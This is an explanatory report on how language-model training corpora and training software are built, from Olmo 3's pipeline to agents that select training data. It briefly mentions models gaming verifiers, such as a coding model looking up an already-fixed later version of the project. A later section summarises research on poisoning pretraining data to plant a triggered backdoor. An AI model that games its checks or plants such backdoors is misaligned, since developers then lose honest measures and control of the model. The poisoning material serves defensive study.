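# Who builds and maintains AI training data and machine-learning software, and whether the work can be automated

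## The work behind a trained model

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters, which start out random and are adjusted little by little by a training program until the predictions are good. Building such a model takes two kinds of work that its users rarely see. Some people prepare the data by gathering text, discarding most of it, and writing the exercises and tests that the model is given later. Others write and repair the software that trains the model and then runs it for the public. AI systems already do part of both jobs.

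Olmo 3 is a convenient model to follow from start to finish because its makers published nearly everything. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, released it in late 2025. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the data, the code and the intermediate versions as well as the finished parameters. The largest version has 32 billion parameters. That is small compared with the leading commercial models of 2026, whose makers disclose much less about how they build them.

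### The corpus

Ettinger and colleagues took most of their raw material from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, starting with 252.6 billion documents. One program extracted the text from the page code. Others removed spam, adult sites, and pages that were very short, very long, full of symbols, or not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Most of those were copies or near-copies, and removing the duplicates left 9.7 billion. A separate crawler collected 238 million PDFs, mainly from academic sites, and the team needed special software to turn their laid-out pages into plain text.

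The finished training mix contained 5.93 trillion tokens (a token is the unit of text a model reads, often a word or part of one), about three quarters of them from web pages. This choosing, cleaning, removing and mixing of text is usually called data curation. It takes engineers who can run a program over billions of files without losing any, and researchers with a view on which text helps a model. The Olmo team had to write its own deduplication tool because ordinary software does not compare tens of billions of documents with each other. Companies assign many people to this work. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), which describes a family of models from the chip maker, credits more than sixty people under "Pretraining Data" and has separate headings for the model's architecture, the training software and the infrastructure.

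### Pretraining

Pretraining is the first and largest training stage. The model predicts each next token in the corpus, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error.

Researchers build the training program on a framework, which is general software for defining and training models, such as PyTorch. When a researcher writes one line that multiplies two tables of numbers, PyTorch finds the right code for the chip, runs it, and keeps track of how each parameter affected the final error, so that the training program can adjust the parameter to reduce that error. The code that does the multiplication on the chip is called a kernel. It has to divide the tables into blocks, bring each block into the chip's fast memory and spread the arithmetic over thousands of small processing units. Two kernels that give the same answer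 can differ greatly in speed. The Olmo team built its own training code on top of PyTorch and added custom kernels for a few resource-intensive operations, including attention, in which the model relates each token to earlier ones.

The main run of the 32-billion-parameter model lasted about six weeks, on 512 and then 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Ettinger and colleagues report a speed of 1,960 tokens per second per chip. Running at that speed without a pause, the chips would have processed roughly 6.9 trillion tokens. They processed 5.5 trillion, so crashes, restarts and other engineering trouble seem to have taken up about a fifth of the time. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide from the company that hosts much of the world's open AI software, criticizes published papers for leaving out this side of the work. Its examples are late-night debugging of the code that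 feeds text to the chips, sudden jumps in the model's error, and a subtle bug in the code that splits one operation across several chips. Machine-learning engineers with a background in distributed computing handle such problems. Kernel writers are a narrower group who need to know a particular chip in detail.

Developers also have to update their software as models change. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), on an open model from Switzerland, lists what the model's developers released so that others could retrace their work: a modified copy of the training library Megatron-LM, a tokenizer that turns input into tokens, a post-training framework, and programs for running tests. In October 2026, Ai2 released a redesigned version of its training code for large "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters to process each token.

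Two shorter stages followed the main training run. In midtraining, Olmo 3 trained on another 100 billion tokens per run, with far more mathematics, code and question-answering, much of it synthetic data generated by other models. It then trained on long documents so that it could handle long inputs. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), about a model trained on AMD chips, describes the same order of stages. The order varies, though. The makers of Llama 3.1 extended their model to long documents before midtraining, and the makers of GLM 4.5 waited until post-training had begun.

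### Post-training

After pretraining, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers post-train it to do so. The team post-trained Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons in writing before it answers, in three steps.

The model first imitated about 2.25 million worked examples. Many of the prompts came from real conversations between people and chatbots, and other AI models wrote the reasoning and the answers. Next it learned from 200,000 pairs of answers. The team produced these cheaply by taking the better answer in each pair from a strong model and the worse one from a much smaller model of the same family. The last step was reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries a task several times and the training program strengthens whatever led to high scores.

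A verifier, which is a program or procedure that decides whether a task was done correctly, scores the model's answers. Suppose the answer key for a mathematics problem gives 1/2 and the model writes 0.5. The verifier used by Ettinger and colleagues converts both to a standard form and returns 1 because they are equal. It returns 0 for a wrong answer. Their verifier for code runs the model's program against a set of tests. Open conversation has no answer key, so a second language model grades the reply between 0 and 1.

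The software problem at this stage is slow text generation, because the model must write out long attempts before they can be scored. In the reinforcement learning run for the large model, twenty machines only generated text while eight updated the parameters, and those eight still spent three quarters of their time waiting. Much of the engineering therefore went into speeding up generation.

Most of Olmo 3's RL tasks end with a single answer. Commercial laboratories also train agents, models that work through a task in many steps. For example, an agent given a program with a failing test opens the files, changes a line, runs the test, reads the error message and tries again. An agent practises in an RL environment, a simulated workplace with tasks and automatic scoring. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, give the example of a cloned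 spreadsheet program in which the agent must make a table of revenue by region from raw figures. The verifier compares the table with a reference solution.

Specialised start-ups build these environments, as do the laboratories and older data suppliers such as Mercor and Surge, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data. Building the simulated program is ordinary engineering, but writing good tasks for it takes different skills. One founder told Barber and Denain that knowledge of the subject and skill at prompting matter more for writing tasks than training in machine learning. Data workers, usually contractors from a large and scattered workforce, write many of the tasks and check each other's. Inside the laboratories, later stages of training can also involve more people than earlier ones. *K2-Horizon* (2026), on a set of open models, credits 11 people with the pretraining data, 17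 with the midtraining data and 30 with the post-training data, though many names appear on all three lists.

### Evaluation and serving

Developers evaluate a model throughout its development. For the stages before post-training, the Olmo team assembled 43 tests and set four of them aside so that nobody would tune the model to them. A software test harness gives every version of the model the same questions and scores the answers in the same way. The data work includes writing questions and keeping them out of the training data, where a model could memorise them. Ettinger and colleagues found complete test sets inside some of the public datasets they used. Their first tool for removing this material missed one well-known benchmark because of a processing error, so someone had to check the tool's results.

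Running the tests took between 10 and 20 percent of the team's computing during work on the post-training recipe. As well as comparing scores, the researchers put a series of questions to the candidate versions and read the answers before choosing one, a practice they call "vibe tests".

Serving means running the finished model for users. A serving program such as vLLM loads the parameters and answers many requests at once, and engineers work on its speed, memory use and cost per answer. The team can be small. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Lialikova, Taekina and colleagues, 2026) lists three people under inference infrastructure (inference means running a trained model) and 17 under data curation and model development. Serving also produces data. About 76,000 of the prompts used to train the large Olmo 3 came from WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with chatbots.

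The first large Think model took 56 days to go from the start of training to evaluation on a cluster of 1,024 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. That figure covers very little of the research, because the team had already worked out its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer.

### Execution, choice and checking

Applying a recipe is different work from finding one, and every job described so far involves both. Each job combines execution (carrying out a step), choice (deciding which step is worth taking) and checking (judging the result).

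Olmo 3's quality filter is a small program that scored 9.7 billion web pages without a human reading along. That is execution, and it has been automatic for as long as there have been corpora of this size. But people picked the examples of good pages that the program learned from, which were sets of instructions and chatbot conversations, and forum threads in which users explain things in simple terms. If they had picked legal judgments, the same program would have kept different pages. The filter's scores also don't show whether the model improved. To find that out, somebody must train a model on the filtered text, train another on different text, and compare the two.

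Laboratories still have to use judgment after comparing training mixes. When Ettinger and colleagues tried a midtraining mix heavy in mathematics and code, the model improved in those subjects but got worse at general questions. No test can determine how much improvement in mathematics and code would justify a given decline on general questions.

So automating one part of the work does not automate the rest. It can even add to the rest, since a machine that produces a hundred candidate datasets in a day leaves a hundred datasets to judge. Using a capable model instead of a simple program does not by itself change this. To remove private information from its PDFs, the Olmo team had two language models read the opening of each document, flag personal details and identify the type of document. But people set the filter's rule, which was based on whether that type of document was meant for the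 public. A research paper that named its author's employer could stay, while a bank statement with the same details had to be removed. Human annotators had worked out over several rounds which types to keep and which to remove.

The three parts do shift, so the distinction between them is less tidy than it looks. To decide how much text on each topic to include, the Olmo team trained many small proxy models on different mixes, and a procedure calculated from their scores which mix should work best. A machine arguably chose the mix, but the team still influenced it by selecting the tests that the procedure tried to improve. When the team substituted tests of mathematics or coding, the procedure produced a different mix. Similarly, a verifier can grade millions of answers, but somebody has to make sure that a high score means a solved task, because models find ways to cheat. Barber and Denain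 heard of coding tasks in which the model could look up a later version of the project that already contained the fix.

Developers can make choices about how to build a model without inventing anything new. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model whose developers took the architecture from one of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models and put their effort into comparing options for the data and the design. *When AI builds itself*, an essay from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, makes a similar distinction. It divides model building into engineering and research, and in both it separates doing the work from choosing the goals and deciding which results to trust.

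### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems. The new systems are also better at building AI systems, so each round of improvement helps produce the next.

People use the term "recursive self-improvement" loosely. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) covers everything from a model that revises its own answer to AI systems that conduct AI research. Anthropic uses the term much more narrowly, for a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. Olmo 3 would meet the broader definition because its predecessor, OLMo 2, wrote the synthetic exercises that taught it to gather information from long documents. But people designed the kinds of exercise and ran the trials that showed the exercises were useful.

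It is unclear whether this division of labour will last, or whether AI systems can take over the work on data and software, including the choosing and the checking. If they can, each model could speed up the making of the next. Full automation would not guarantee this self-reinforcing progress, however, because improvements may become harder to find as fast as the systems become better at finding them.

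## How web pages become a training corpus, and who sets the rules

Ettinger and colleagues published counts for each step in building Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. The table follows its web pages.

| Step | Pages in | Pages out | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on spam, length, symbols, repetition and language | 252.6 billion | 38.8 billion | 15% |
| Removing exact copies | 38.8 billion | 12.8 billion | 33% |
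| Removing near-copies | 12.8 billion | 9.8 billion | 77% |
| Removing repeated passages | 9.8 billion | 9.7 billion | 99% (86% of the text) |
| Selecting by quality and topic | 9.7 billion | 3.15 billion | 33% |

About one page in eighty ended up in the training mix.

### Crawling and text extraction

The pages came from 104 crawls by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that the entrepreneur Gil Elbaz founded in 2007. Common Crawl has about 18 staff and gets most of its money from Elbaz's family foundation. Amazon hosts the archive for free. Common Crawl's crawler prioritises pages near the centre of the web's network of links and obeys robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner can tell crawlers to stay away. According to a Mozilla Foundation study that Common Crawl cites, at least 64 percent of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 used its data.

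Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes a crawl that took about two and a half weeks and collected 2.10 billion pages from 40.8 million hosts. Only 479 million of the addresses were new to the archive, so anyone who combines many crawls gets many copies of the same page. When Ai2 built its first open corpus, *Dolma* (2024), it removed more than half of the documents because their addresses had already appeared.

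Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version of each page, but this version still contains menus and other clutter. *DataComp-LM* (DCLM; Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of building a corpus by training otherwise identical models on different text. The models were scored on 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Models trained on Common Crawl's plain-text version scored 20.7, while those trained on text extracted by the programs Resiliparse and Trafilatura scored 24.1 and 24.5. Resiliparse runs eight times as fast as Trafilatura, and Ai2 chose it for Dolma 3.

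### Filtering by rule

The first filters are crude. In Dolma 3, a blocklist of addresses removed 0.9 percent of the pool. Limits on length removed 40 percent, limits on symbols 22 percent, and a rule against repetitive text 13 percent. Other rules deleted lines such as "items in cart" and removed pages that were mostly such lines or had too many odd sentences. A language classifier, which estimates how likely a text is to be English, removed another 6.2 billion pages. Because it is slow, it ran near the end, when fewer pages were left.

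Ettinger and colleagues paid about $11,300 for the computing in this whole stage. Finding good rules costs more, as *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) shows. The team built a corpus at Hugging Face from 96 crawls. They calculated more than fifty statistics on a better and a worse sample of web text, looked for the ones on which the samples differed, and picked cutoffs by eye, which gave them 16 candidate rules. They then trained models on the text that remained after applying each rule, compared the models' scores, and kept three of the rules.

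One of the three rules removes a page if 12 percent or fewer of its lines end in punctuation. Google's older C4 corpus used a harsher version that deleted every line without final punctuation. The C4 rule also raised scores, but it removed about 30 percent of the tokens, while the new rule removed 10 percent.

Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 models to make all their decisions, using about 80,000 hours on H100 chips in total. At $2 an hour, the price Ettinger and colleagues assumed for their own chips, that is $160,000, fourteen times what Ai2 spent on running its filters. *FLUX* (2026), which compares pipelines for Common Crawl, describes the pipelines' designs as largely alike and attributes the differences in quality to the choice of filters and thresholds.

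A bad threshold can remove billions of useful pages. A standard rule drops any page on which fewer than 80 percent of the characters are letters. The rule is meant to catch garbled text, but it also catches mathematics, because formulas are full of symbols. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lowered that cutoff to 26 percent, loosened two other rules and abolished five. It also exempted pages on mathematics, science and code from all the rules. The revised rules kept 34.2 billion of its 39.1 billion pages, while the old ones would have kept 12.7 billion.

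A quality model later removed 11 billion of those 34.2 billion pages, so not all of the rescued text was good. Still, models trained on the finished corpus scored 1.8 percent better on average than models trained on rival corpora, though that result reflects the whole method, not only the rules. *DeGenTWeb* (2026) reports a similar problem in Dolma, where a punctuation rule discarded many valid pages because of their footers and other boilerplate.

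### Finding near-copies

A program can easily find exact copies by comparing hashes, which are short numbers derived from the full text of each page. Identical texts have identical hashes, but changing a single date changes the hash, so this method misses near-copies. Checking every pair among 12.8 billion pages would take about 80 quintillion comparisons, so most teams use a shortcut called MinHash, which goes back to 1997 work by the computer scientist Andrei Broder.

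MinHash begins by cutting each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words. The similarity *s* of two documents is the number of runs they share, divided by the number of distinct runs in the two combined. If two pages contain 900 distinct runs between them and share 720, *s* is 0.8.

A hash function then gives every run a random-looking number, and the program keeps only the smallest number in each document. Every run in the two documents is equally likely to have the smallest number overall, and the documents' minimums match exactly when the run with that number occurs in both. The minimums therefore match with probability *s*. A single match is weak evidence, so the program repeats the procedure with many hash functions.

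It divides the resulting minimums into *b* bands of *r* each, and counts two documents as a match if they agree on every number in at least one band. The probability of a match follows in four steps:

- All *r* numbers in a given band agree with probability *s*^*r*.
- The band fails to match with probability 1 − *s*^*r*.
- All *b* bands fail with probability (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*.
- At least one band matches with probability 1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*.

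Penedo and colleagues used 14 bands of 8 hashes each. For two documents with a similarity of 0.75, the probability that a given band matches is *s*^*r* = 0.75^8, or about 0.100, so a given band fails to match with probability 0.900. All 14 fail with probability 0.900^14, or about 0.23, which leaves a 77 percent chance that at least one matches. At a similarity of 0.8, a given band matches with probability 0.168, and the chance of at least one match rises to 92 percent. The program does not need to compare every pair of documents, because it can sort them by the contents of each band and look only at those with identical contents.

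Dolma 3 used 26 bands of 11. The formula gives these chances of a match for the two settings:

| Similarity | 14 bands of 8 | 26 bands of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% | 1% |
| 0.70 | 56% | 41% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 67% |
| 0.80 | 92% | 90% |
| 0.85 | 99% | 99% |

More hashes make the cutoff sharper but take more computing. RefinedWeb, an earlier corpus, used 9,000 per document. Penedo and colleagues used 112 and accepted more errors near the cutoff. Their setting is still in use. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a paper on a Turkish model, describes the same 14 bands of 8 hashes.

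The program then joins matching documents into clusters. If A matches B and B matches C, all three end up together, even if A and C have less in common. To remove false matches, Ettinger and colleagues calculated the actual similarities within most clusters and used a stricter MinHash for the largest ones. Pipelines also differ in which copy they keep. Penedo and colleagues kept one at random, while Ettinger and colleagues kept the most recent. The pipeline in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) ranks the copies by source and quality.

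The most consequential decision is how widely to search for duplicates. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 crawls, which left 4 trillion tokens. To their surprise, the resulting model was hardly better than one trained on text with the duplicates left in. They examined a 2013 crawl that had lost 90 percent of its text and found that a model trained on the remaining 10 percent did worse than one trained on the removed text. The remaining pages contained more advertisements and incoherent keyword lists, while many better pages had been removed because they also appeared in later crawls. Removing duplicates only within each crawl left 20 trillion tokens and produced a better model.

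Other teams still search for copies across crawls. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) acknowledges the FineWeb result but keeps the wider search, arguing that a larger supply of text makes the loss less serious. Ettinger and colleagues also removed copies across crawls, planning to repeat the best pages later.

MinHash misses some copies. Li, Zhou and colleagues found clusters of up to hundreds of thousands of pages that shared a template but had different figures, such as salary calculators for each American state. They added a second method that compares meaning, but even in the most similar group of pairs, 28 percent of those it flagged were not duplicates.

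The same passage can also appear on pages that are otherwise different. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) cites a drop-down menu listing the months, which occurred 156,000 times in Common Crawl. For Dolma 3, a separate program looked for repeated strings of at least 500 bytes and removed 14 percent of the remaining text.

### Quality classifiers

A page can satisfy every rule and still be of little use, so most teams also train a quality classifier like the one for Olmo 3. Li, Fang and colleagues trained theirs on about 400,000 documents, half labelled as good and half sampled at random from web text. They used fastText, software that learns which words and pairs of neighbouring words distinguish the two halves. They then scored every page in the corpus with the classifier and kept the top 10 percent.

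Li, Fang and colleagues measured the influence of the good examples by changing only those and training a 7-billion-parameter model on each resulting corpus. With Wikipedia articles as the good examples, the model scored 35.7 on the 22 tasks. A mixture of Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit, similar to the one OpenAI used for GPT-3, gave 37.5. The best score, 41.0, came from combining a set of instructions and answers with popular posts from the forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

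Forum posts make a better standard for selecting web pages than an encyclopedia does. In the same project, human ratings of quality were a poor guide to which pages help a model. Asking a language model whether each page was helpful worked less well than using fastText.

A language model can supply the labels instead. To build a smaller corpus, FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a much smaller program to imitate the ratings, applied it to all of FineWeb, and kept pages that scored at least 3, which reduced the corpus from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. Training a model on the selected text instead of FineWeb raised its score from 33 to 37 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and from 46 to 57 percent on ARC, a set of school science questions.

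The wording of the prompt shaped the corpus. The team told Llama to look for knowledge at primary and middle school level, to avoid favouring highly technical pages. The selection contained more about education and history than FineWeb, and less about business, entertainment and travel. Models trained on it were better at predicting Wikipedia articles on mathematics and worse at predicting Reddit posts. A filter that raises exam scores can therefore remove knowledge that the exams do not cover.

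Teams also disagree about how much to discard. The DCLM classifier removed 90 percent of the text that reached it, while the one in *Decouple Searching from Training* removed about 3 percent of the English text. Ettinger and colleagues sorted pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, discarded the bottom 40 percent of each topic, and repeated the best pages up to seven times. In trials with small models, this method beat every simple cutoff they tried.

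### Mixing the sources

The last step sets the proportions of web text, academic papers, code and other material. Ai2 had 9.3 trillion tokens to draw on and wanted about 6 trillion. To choose the proportions, the team trained small proxy models with 30 million parameters each, about five for every category of text.

The team chose a mix with a much larger share of science, mathematics and software than the web has. It repeated text to increase code from 137 billion tokens to 409 billion, and mathematical web pages from 34 billion to 152 billion. It cut other web text from 8.1 trillion tokens to 4.5 trillion. When the team tested its new balance of web topics on a larger model, most results improved, but those on 13 of 54 tests got slightly worse.

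The sources kept changing during this work. The PDFs, for instance, were ready much later than the rest. To avoid repeating all the trials, the team kept the proportions it had already chosen and treated that mix as a single source when it added the new material.

A rule that helps one corpus may harm another. Li, Fang and colleagues found that adding Wikipedia, books and scientific papers improved three weaker web corpora but lowered the score of their own, more selective corpus by 1.2 points. *K2-Horizon* chose its mix using scores predicted for a full-sized training run instead of scores measured in small trials, and ended up with a large share of web text. Models had written or rewritten about 10 trillion of the 22 trillion tokens in that corpus.

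Small trials are usually informative, though. Li, Fang and colleagues tested ten ways of building a corpus on models of several sizes. The scores of models with 400 million parameters correlated at 0.84 with those of 7-billion-parameter models, and the correlation rose to 0.98 for models with 3 billion. A trial takes 26 chip-hours at 400 million parameters and 3,700 at 7 billion. Trials that use little compute and end in a score also suit AI agents, which have begun to search for selection rules.

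But small trials can be misleading about duplicates. Penedo and colleagues simulated a corpus in which every document occurs 100 times. In a random sample of a billion tokens, almost every document was unique, so training a model on that sample would not have revealed the problem.

### Who does the work

The pipeline takes few people to run. In the pipeline that *MoganBert-TR* describes, a single pass checks the language, applies the rules, masks personal information and scores quality, and new crawls go through month by month. Engineers can save money by ordering the steps well. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German-first model whose developers arranged their filters so that the early ones removed as much text as possible. They kept 0.94 trillion of 4.83 trillion words.

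Open-science groups publish the most about choosing and testing the rules. *The FineWeb Datasets* has eight authors, all at Hugging Face, and *DataComp-LM* has 59, from universities, companies and nonprofits. Ai2 credits 19 people with work on the data for its base model. Ten are listed for acquiring data and 14 for curation tools and experiments, with five on both lists. These are counts of contributors, not of full-time jobs. Companies also have in-house teams. *CuraWeb* has 15 authors, all at Meituan, a Chinese technology company.

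Much of the software is shared. Hugging Face released Datatrove, the program used to build FineWeb, and *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a 20.7-trillion-token corpus built with Datatrove and custom additions. Nvidia offers a similar toolkit called NeMo Curator. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a corpus of translated text, used NeMo Curator to remove test questions from the data for an experiment.

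Much less is known about the leading closed laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers. Penedo and colleagues describe curation methods as closely guarded trade secrets, and even companies that release a model's parameters often don't release its training data. Outsiders generally cannot tell which thresholds these companies use, what their classifiers treat as good text, what share of pages they keep, or how many people make the decisions. Their basic steps are probably not very different, but their tests may be much larger.

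### Test questions and planted documents

To keep test questions out of the training data, teams usually list every run of 8 to 13 words in the questions and remove matching text from the corpus. Li, Fang and colleagues removed the overlaps they found with two popular tests and trained the model again. Its scores did not fall, and its MMLU score rose from 51.8 to 52.7 percent. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) describes a similar check on the DCLM corpus. Only 0.13 percent of the corpus's entries shared a run of 13 words with a test, and the selection rule being studied still helped after those entries were removed.

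Those results are reassuring only about copied questions. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites earlier work in which paraphrased questions escaped this kind of search and still raised scores. Translated questions can escape it too. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a four-stage search of post-training data that also looks for paraphrases. The search removed 20,671 examples, about 0.09 percent of the total, but these matched 6 percent of all the questions in 30 tests. Developers use the same tests to choose between versions of a model, so leaked questions can lead them to pick a worse one.

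People can also plant text on purpose. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested how much planted text it takes to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training data to make the model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. Each document consisted of ordinary text, the trigger phrase and random tokens.

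The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make large models harder to attack. If the number of documents needed stays about the same, a larger corpus does not make the attack harder.

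The experiment has limits. Producing gibberish is a fairly harmless behaviour, and in a related test with a different backdoor, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Souly and colleagues also put the documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the filters, which seem likely to reject pages of random text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines how an attacker could get text into the training data through public comment sections. It estimates a 0.15 percent probability of inclusion across Common Crawl, which could affect more documents than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3.

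## Agents that choose training data

Researchers find selection rules by trial and error, as the FineWeb team did, and an AI agent can work the same way. The agent inspects the available data and writes a selection rule as a short program. Other software applies the rule, trains a small model on the selected data, tests the model and returns the score. The agent then revises the rule and tries again.

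People still set the limits of the search. They supply the pool of data, decide how much of it a rule may select, and choose the model and the tests.

### Ten thousand examples out of 665,000

*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces Curation-Bench, a benchmark that measures how well general-purpose coding agents choose training data. In the main task, the agent chooses data for training LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. It selects 10,000 examples from a pool of 665,000, most of which pair a picture with questions and answers. The agent may write any selection program, but it can't change the training recipe or the tests, and a separate program checks each selection for copied test questions. The agent gets ten attempts per session and sees the trained model's scores on eight tests after each one.

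The table shows the average score on those tests, and how much of the improvement from training on the full pool each selection achieved.

| Training data | Average score | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 0% |
| 10,000 at random, average of ten runs | 31.9 | 37% |
| 10,000 at random, best of ten runs | 32.5 | 45% |
| 10,000 from ARDS (human-designed) | 33.2 | 53% |
| 10,000 from ICONS (human-designed) | 33.3 | 54% |
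| 10,000 from LESS (human-designed) | 33.6 | 58% |
| 10,000 chosen by the best agent without extra guidance | 33.7 | 59% |
| All 665,000 | 37.1 | 100% |

The best agent was Anthropic's Claude Code, running the Opus 4.7 model. It scored 33.7, the average of the best attempt from each of three sessions. Training on the full pool raises the score from 28.8 to 37.1, a gain of 8.3 points. Training on the agent's selections raised it by 4.9 points, 59 percent of the full gain, with 1.5 percent of the data.

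However, most of this gain has little to do with the agent's choices. The best of ten random selections added 3.7 points, or 45 percent. This is a fairer comparison than the random average, because the agent's figure is also the best of ten attempts. By this comparison, the agent's rule added 1.2 points.

The agent also slightly outscored ICONS and ARDS, two published selection methods. But Kang and colleagues drew the 10,000 examples for each at random from a larger set that the method had selected, so the methods didn't make the final choice. LESS, a good existing method that estimates how much each example would help on the target tests, came within 0.1 points of the agent, and its calculations took about as much computing as the agent's ten attempts. The agent's practical advantage is that nobody had to adapt it to the task, whereas the team had to write a new version of LESS.

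How much an agent gains depends on the pool of data it selects from. On three other combinations of model and dataset, Claude Code beat random selection by only 0.4 points. It did much better with a pool of raw web images and captions. A model that matches pictures to text averaged 16.6 percent on 38 tasks when trained on Claude Code's selection, compared with 14.7 percent using the strongest published filter tested and 13.4 percent using the whole pool. Raw web data probably contains many more bad examples, so a selection rule has more to remove.

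### Adjusting a rule or changing it

The agents did the mechanical work reliably, causing fewer than ten crashes in more than 500 attempts. But they explored few ideas. In a typical Claude Code session, only two of the ten attempts introduced a new kind of rule. The first attempt balanced the pool's sources and left out conversations without pictures. The second also favoured long answers, which lowered the score. The other eight changed only how many examples came from each source.

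Three of those later attempts set new records of 33.63, 33.70 and 33.74. These differences mean little, because the ten random selections differed from each other by up to a full point. The agent may have been fitting its proportions to noise.

Kang and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable over a short session. Changing a proportion takes one line of code and keeps whatever already worked. A new kind of rule may require an extra model or a preliminary training run, and may well fail at first. When the team gave the agent a list of possible strategies, the share of attempts with a new kind of rule rose from 27 to 43 percent, but the best score stayed at 34.0. The agent would mention an advanced method in its plan but then implement its simplest version.

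The team then made the agent adapt a published method on every attempt. It had to pick one from a library of summaries, explain why it suited the task, and turn it into working code. It also had to rotate between types of method. The share of new kinds of rule rose to 67 percent, and the best score rose to 34.9. The winning rule selected examples on which the model made large errors, because it could learn the most from them. The rule then removed roughly the worst 5 percent, which Kang and colleagues describe as the noisiest responses. This combination, which no human designed, used 10,000 examples and beat selections of 100,000 from ICONS (34.5) and ARDS (34.1).

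That was the best of only three sessions, though. They averaged 34.0, and the worst reached 32.6, about the same as the best random selection. A different requirement, to state evidence and a hypothesis before each attempt, lowered the average to 32.9. Forced adaptation clearly changed what the agent tried, but there is weaker evidence that it reliably improves the result. OpenAI's Codex agent also improved when forced to adapt, from 33.5 to 34.3.

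### Tests that the agent never sees

In Curation-Bench, the tests that guide the agent also determine its final score. An agent that tries ten rules and keeps the best may end up with one that happens to suit those tests. In *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs*, a controlled study from October 2026, Ding, Shen and colleagues used separate tests for guidance and final scoring. Their agents, running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, selected 384 of 3,840 worked solutions for training a 7-billion-parameter model. In the mathematics task, the agents saw the model's scores on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American competition. The team then tested the chosen model on the 2025 AIME and three other sets of problems, and never showed the agents those results.

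The main measure was the share of problems that the model solved at least once in several tries (32 for the AIME). On the 2025 AIME, the model trained on agent-selected data solved 14 of 30 problems (46.7 percent), compared with 10 (33.3 percent) for a model trained on a random selection. The average across all four hidden sets was 65.6 percent, compared with 59.7 percent for random selection. The share of individual answers that were correct differed less, at 45.3 and 43.6 percent. These figures come from the best of three runs, which the team picked by the visible score. Agents that selected programming solutions also beat random selection on the hidden tests, by a smaller margin.

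As in Curation-Bench, Ding and colleagues found that agents can beat random selection and that the way people organise the agents' work matters. They assigned planning, programming and analysis to separate agents and had them keep a shared record of findings. This system did better than a version without the record, in which each rule started from scratch, so its success didn't come only from making many guesses.

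The agents also changed their ideas more than those in Curation-Bench usually did. In the programming task, they found that repetitive solutions seemed harmful, but a rule favouring shorter solutions failed. They then replaced repetitive solutions with less repetitive ones of similar length, and the visible score rose by 3.2 points over their starting rule. The newer model and the shared record could both have contributed to this. The study did not compare the agents with human-designed selection rules, so it does not show whether the agents would beat an expert.

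It does show the danger of searching for too long. In runs with three planning agents working in parallel, the average visible score rose from 45.6 to 54.4 percent, but the score on the 2025 AIME peaked at 46.7 percent and then fell to 41.1, which was still better than random selection. The fall amounts to five problems out of 90 across three runs, so it could partly be chance, but it is also what would happen if the later rules fitted the visible problems too closely. Kang and colleagues found that scores kept improving when they extended sessions from ten attempts to fifty, but they used scores from visible tests, which could not have shown such a decline.

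An agent can also search for data outside the pool. *DataMaster* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which some steps look for datasets online and others clean and combine them. One of the resulting models scored 31.0 percent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 30.4 percent for the developer's own post-trained version. Searching the web makes the data harder to check, because online datasets vary in quality and often have unclear licences.

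### Searching for a rule for web text

The choice of pretraining text can greatly affect how long training takes. nanochat, a small open-source project by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, records how quickly people can train a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. In March 2026, the time fell 27 percent, from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, when the project replaced its corpus, FineWeb-Edu, with Nvidia's ClimbMix. *Nemotron-CLIMB* describes the method behind ClimbMix, which did not involve an agent. Researchers group web pages into clusters, and a conventional search procedure uses small models to find good proportions in which to mix them.

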